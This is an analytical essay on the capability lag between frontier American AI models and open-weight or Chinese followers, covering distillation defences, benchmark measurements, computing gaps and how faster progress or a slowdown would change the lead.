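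Model developers have some advantages over chipmakers. They see every request, while a chipmaker may not know where a chip goes after the sale. They can also change their defences at any time, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026. And they don't need to stop every trace, because a follower that wants millions of examples for each new model has to keep collecting them.

But each company can protect only its own models, and a follower that loses access to Claude will look for another strong teacher. Anthropic therefore wants other model developers, and the cloud companies that resell their models, to adopt defences together. Sequoia expects enforcement to make distillation harder, slower and more expensive for Chinese companies, but doubts that it can stop state-backed distillation.

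## How long a lead lasts when AI progress speeds up

If the new defences work, followers should fall further behind the frontier, and by late 2026 some news reports suggested that this was already happening. The measurements are less clear, partly because researchers use different methods to measure the lag, which is the time between a frontier model reaching a level of capability and a follower's model reaching it.

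### How far behind followers are

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag between the best open-weight model and the most recent date when the world's best model was not clearly stronger. The lag averaged four months, compared with the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

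"Clearly stronger" makes this a lenient test. Because the index scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. When it instead required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The size of the gap suggests an even longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

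The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only skill at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, giving models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also had the models carry out long attacks on simulated company networks on their own. In a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's tests of models from 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months, so the followers were getting closer on cyberattacks.

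AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built a working attack on Google Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests. Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. On this one benchmark, a follower had caught up with a record-breaking model in about four months. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived".

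Public benchmarks probably make followers look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. *How far behind are open models*, a post from the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, Epoch AI's four-month estimate of the gap would be closer to eight months. But the post also notes that some outside companies run open models badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests.

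### Where "six to nine months" came from

By the autumn, published estimates of the gap ran from six to nine months, compared with four earlier. The nine comes from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which starts from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months and predicts that the gap could reach nine as Chinese developers lose access to chips and to American models' output. The article gives no calculation for that number.

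Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI for a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October and describes it as being about cyber capabilities. On a separate cyber index, GLM-5.3 scored where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI built that index from about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly test how well a model can construct attacks on software flaws (*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). The four-month figure comes from the general index, so the two figures don't form a trend.

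Chinese models trail US models by about seven months on average, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the lag at six and a half months. It also quotes David Sacks, who argued that the US should hurry because it is "only six to nine months ahead".

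| What the researchers compared | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks (AISI) | Open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks (AISI) | Two open models from April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
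| Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyberattacks (Barry) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The newest restrictions can't have caused Barry's result, because GLM-5.3 came out in August, before Anthropic announced its stronger defences in October and before the US rule on renting advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November.

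New tests explain part of the gap on another index, from Artificial Analysis, which recently added benchmarks on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 65 on the index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scores 47. American companies also released stronger models in the meantime, and Tom's Hardware doesn't separate the two effects.

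The restrictions may have started to matter since then. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on safeguards against distillation. But GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released instead, so it would take longer to train anyway.

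Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That would increase its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as the last, because a follower's lag grows by a day each day until its next release. If Moonshot's models are three months behind at release, its lag grows from three months to nine over a six-month interval and averages six. Over a 12-month interval, it averages nine. Epoch AI uses the best open model from any developer, so its figure would rise by less if other followers released models in between.

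### What makes up the lag

A follower that needs a frontier model's output to reach its level has to wait for the model to go on sale, collect the output and train on it. The lag, $L$, counted from the day the frontier developer finishes its model, is therefore at least

$$L \ge W + C + T$$

where $W$ is the time the frontier developer keeps the model to itself, $C$ is the time it takes to collect data and $T$ is the time it takes to train.

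Epoch AI dates models by public release, which leaves out $W$. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead to account for it, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold their best models internally while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Collecting data can take as little as two weeks, as in DeepSeek's July campaign, and Epoch AI uses three months as a rough length for a new training run. Together these give a lag of at least five and a half months, of which three and a half would show up in public comparisons.

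Training can take less than three months. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. It made GLM-5.3 by further training the same pretrained model, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* quotes the company as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". A follower can also reach a level without help from the leader's model, and then the formula doesn't apply.

Whether keeping a model private helps the leader depends on how much followers rely on copying. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Lambert argues that American companies spend months testing models before release, and that Chinese labs use that time to keep improving their own benchmark scores. He thinks this is probably the largest reason they stay at the frontier. If he is right, a longer wait makes the gap between released models look smaller. But if followers mostly copy, a longer wait delays them by the same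 amount, so the gap between released models stays the same and the true gap, which includes unreleased models, grows. ChinaTalk expects something closer to this, because a six-month delay would leave Chinese labs without about six months of new models to learn from.

Mythos Preview is a partial test of Lambert's account. Only selected organisations had access to it, yet GLM-5.3 matched it on the Chrome benchmark, as we would expect from that account. But Anthropic put Fable 5, which is about as strong, on general sale before GLM-5.3 came out, and says Zhipu used leading American models to help develop its model's cyber skills.

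### Why the same lag can mean a bigger gap

If progress speeds up and the lag stays the same, followers are further behind in what their models can do. One way to measure this is the time horizon, the length of the tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. If the time horizon doubles every $D$ months, a developer that is $L$ months ahead can handle tasks longer by a factor of

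$$2^{L/D}$$

The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's finding that the time horizon for cyberattacks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones. That lag is one doubling, so the closed models' time horizon was about twice as long. The best closed models could do tasks that take an expert about three hours, so the best open ones could presumably do tasks of about an hour and a half.

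| Lag | Capability doubles every 6 months | Every 4 months | Every 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times | 2.8 times | 16 times |
| 9 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 64 times |

If the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every four months, a follower six months behind has a model that can do tasks of almost six hours when the leader's can do 16-hour tasks. If the doubling time falls to a month and a half, the follower's model can do only one-hour tasks. Even if the follower halved its lag to three months at the same time, the leader's model could do tasks four times as long as the follower's, up from 2.8 times before the speedup. To keep the ratio at 2.8, the follower would have to cut its lag to two and a quarter months, which is less than the three months Epoch AI gives for the training run alone.

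The table is for a constant pace throughout the lag. If the pace changed, the gap depends on how many doublings the leader achieved in the last $L$ months. For example, if the doubling time fell from 4 months to 1.5 only three months ago, the leader has made 2.75 doublings in the last six months. The gap is then 6.7 times, instead of the 16 times that a constant doubling time of 1.5 months would give.

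A model that can do tasks 16 times longer may not be 16 times as valuable, because many customers don't need the longest tasks done and can get the capability of a few months ago cheaply. AISI found that on tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

### Whether more computing outweighs copying

Epoch AI thinks developers with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't make up the difference. To close the gap, a follower needs methods that help it much more than they help the leader.

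Epoch AI doubts that followers can out-invent the leaders. Most developers use most of their computing for experiments, and the leaders can run more of them, though a shortage of chips may push followers to find efficient methods. Some inventions also save more computing at larger scales. An early-career researcher earns more at the leading companies, roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

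Ideas spread between companies, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing to train R1 as OpenAI had used for o1, though the o1 figure is a guess. But ideas also spread from followers to leaders, especially when followers publish their models. A follower also still has to do the training while the leader keeps advancing.

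The remaining method is distillation, and its several-fold saving probably isn't enough to let followers keep up either. Epoch AI doesn't rule out that they could, particularly if someone makes another breakthrough as big as reasoning models.

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so on these figures each doubling is worth three and a quarter months, and distillation helps Chinese developers as much as quadrupling their computing would. That agrees with Epoch AI's estimate of "several-fold", but both estimates draw on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, where the savings differed enormously between tests.

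Faster progress affects a lead based on computing differently from a lead based on waiting and training time. If capability doubles every four months, a 13-month computing lead is worth 3.25 doublings. If better methods then cut the doubling time to a month and a half for everyone, a follower could cover those doublings in about five months. The lead would shrink from 13 months to five, but the leader's models would still handle tasks about ten times as long, so a shorter lag wouldn't necessarily mean that followers were catching up. A three-month training run would still take three months, and that time would be worth more doublings.

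The computing gap could widen too. Tom's Hardware compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip, which can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations per second, with an Nvidia Rubin chip that can do 35 quadrillion in demanding work. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours, so they have less money to spend on the chips they can get. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap may be "actually widening". Epoch AI doesn't expect it to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the longer run.

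### What brings followers closer

Once somebody has built a model with a given capability, others can match it with much less computing. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group that researches AI policy, estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing could match the leader's model seven to ten months later. Amodei guesses that it falls by a factor of four a year, in which case the follower would need about 20 months.

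The MIRI estimate is high partly because it compares later models with earlier ones that reached the same score. It therefore includes the effect of everything that helped followers, such as distillation, published research and tuning for well-known benchmarks. It is weak evidence of how fast the frontier can advance, because nobody has yet shown a cheaper way to reach capabilities that no model has. The leader can also use any method its followers discover, with ten times the computing power.

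A follower can save on human data by waiting. Frontier developers pay high prices for the newest training environments and expert datasets, and ChinaTalk's author says vendors often sell the same material to others months later for much less. In his illustration, the later buyer pays a tenth of the price. At that rate, if a frontier developer pays $10 million for 10,000 tasks at $1,000 each, a follower can buy them for $1 million and put the other $9 million into computing. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent this. A frontier developer could insist on exclusive rights, but it would have to pay the vendor for the lost sales.

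Open releases mostly help developers who are further behind, since the best open models themselves trail the closed frontier. That help depends on companies continuing to release open models, and Alibaba, among others, has recently leaned towards closed releases.

ChinaTalk's author thinks Chinese labs have copied most in agentic coding, where a model edits files and runs tests on its own, and that they are closest to American labs there. Hiding a model's reasoning does less to prevent copying in this field, because Claude's edits and commands stay visible and tests show whether the code works. Agentic coding is also the skill that could help followers most, because AI research consists largely of writing software and a follower can use the skill to speed up its own research.

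### When AI speeds up the leader's research

Epoch AI says frontier developers could widen their lead even if the difference in computing power stays the same, because they can run more copies of better models to do their research. It calls this a "wildcard" and thinks the gains so far may be noticeable but not decisive, though it expects that to change within a few years.

A year of progress at today's pace is three doublings. Suppose the leader makes that much progress in the next 12 months. Its AI then speeds up research, so the second year's worth of progress takes six months, the third takes three, and the fourth takes a month and a half. One follower goes through the same stages six months later. Another copies the leader well enough to stay three months behind.

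| Months from now | Leader's progress, in years at today's pace | Gap to the follower six months behind | Gap to the copier three months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 18 | 2 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 21 | 3 | 23 times | 8 times |
| 22.5 | 4 | 108 times | 23 times |

Both followers stay the same number of months behind, but the gap in progress grows very quickly because the leader makes more progress each month. Halving the lag delays this by less and less. The copier, with half the lag, falls eight times behind three months later than the other follower does, but 23 times behind only a month and a half later.

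The example is generous to followers in assuming that their research speeds up as much as the leader's did at the same stage. A follower with a tenth of the computing could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, so its lag would grow in months as well. A leader could also keep its best model for its own research, leaving followers to learn from whatever older model was on sale.

But keeping the best models private has a drawback. Lambert points out that if self-improvement turns out to need data from users, Chinese developers could benefit enormously from releasing models sooner. A follower's researchers can also use the leader's public models in their work, as long as they have access.

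The gap also keeps growing only if the speed-up continues. Suppose the easy discoveries have run out by month 18, so each further year's worth of progress takes 12 months again. At month 24 the leader has made two and a half years' worth of progress and the six-month follower has made two, so the gap is back to 2.8 times. A leader that wanted to do something its followers couldn't prevent would have had a few months to do it. Anyone who expects a lasting lead has to explain why the leader wouldn't slow down first.

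### If the leader slows down

In September Amodei called on the industry to slow frontier development. A common objection is that Chinese developers would carry on at the same speed and take the lead, which would be a strong argument if they made most of their progress alone. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own computing, talent and data, and those that come from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased environments, espionage and the use of American models. If American progress slowed, Chinese developers would get less from the United States.

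A ChinaTalk article estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones closely, about twice the measured lag. On this basis, it argues that the United States would lose part of its lead by slowing down, but probably not all of it.

His numbers also allow a rough estimate for a complete stop. Chinese developers would reach the American level in about seven months if everything they have copied kept helping them, or in about 13 months if they had to redo that work themselves.

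A partial slowdown would shorten the lead by less. If the American labs halved their computing, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight. By IFP's estimate, losing that one doubling would shorten a lead of six and a half months by about three. The estimate is probably too pessimistic for the leader, because it assumes that distillation would help followers just as much when new American models arrived more slowly.

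Tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention among the kinds of help Chinese developers get from the United States, because it is plausibly important and comparatively easy to fix. If IFP is right about the value of distillation, stopping it completely would add as much to the American lead as quadrupling the American advantage in computing.
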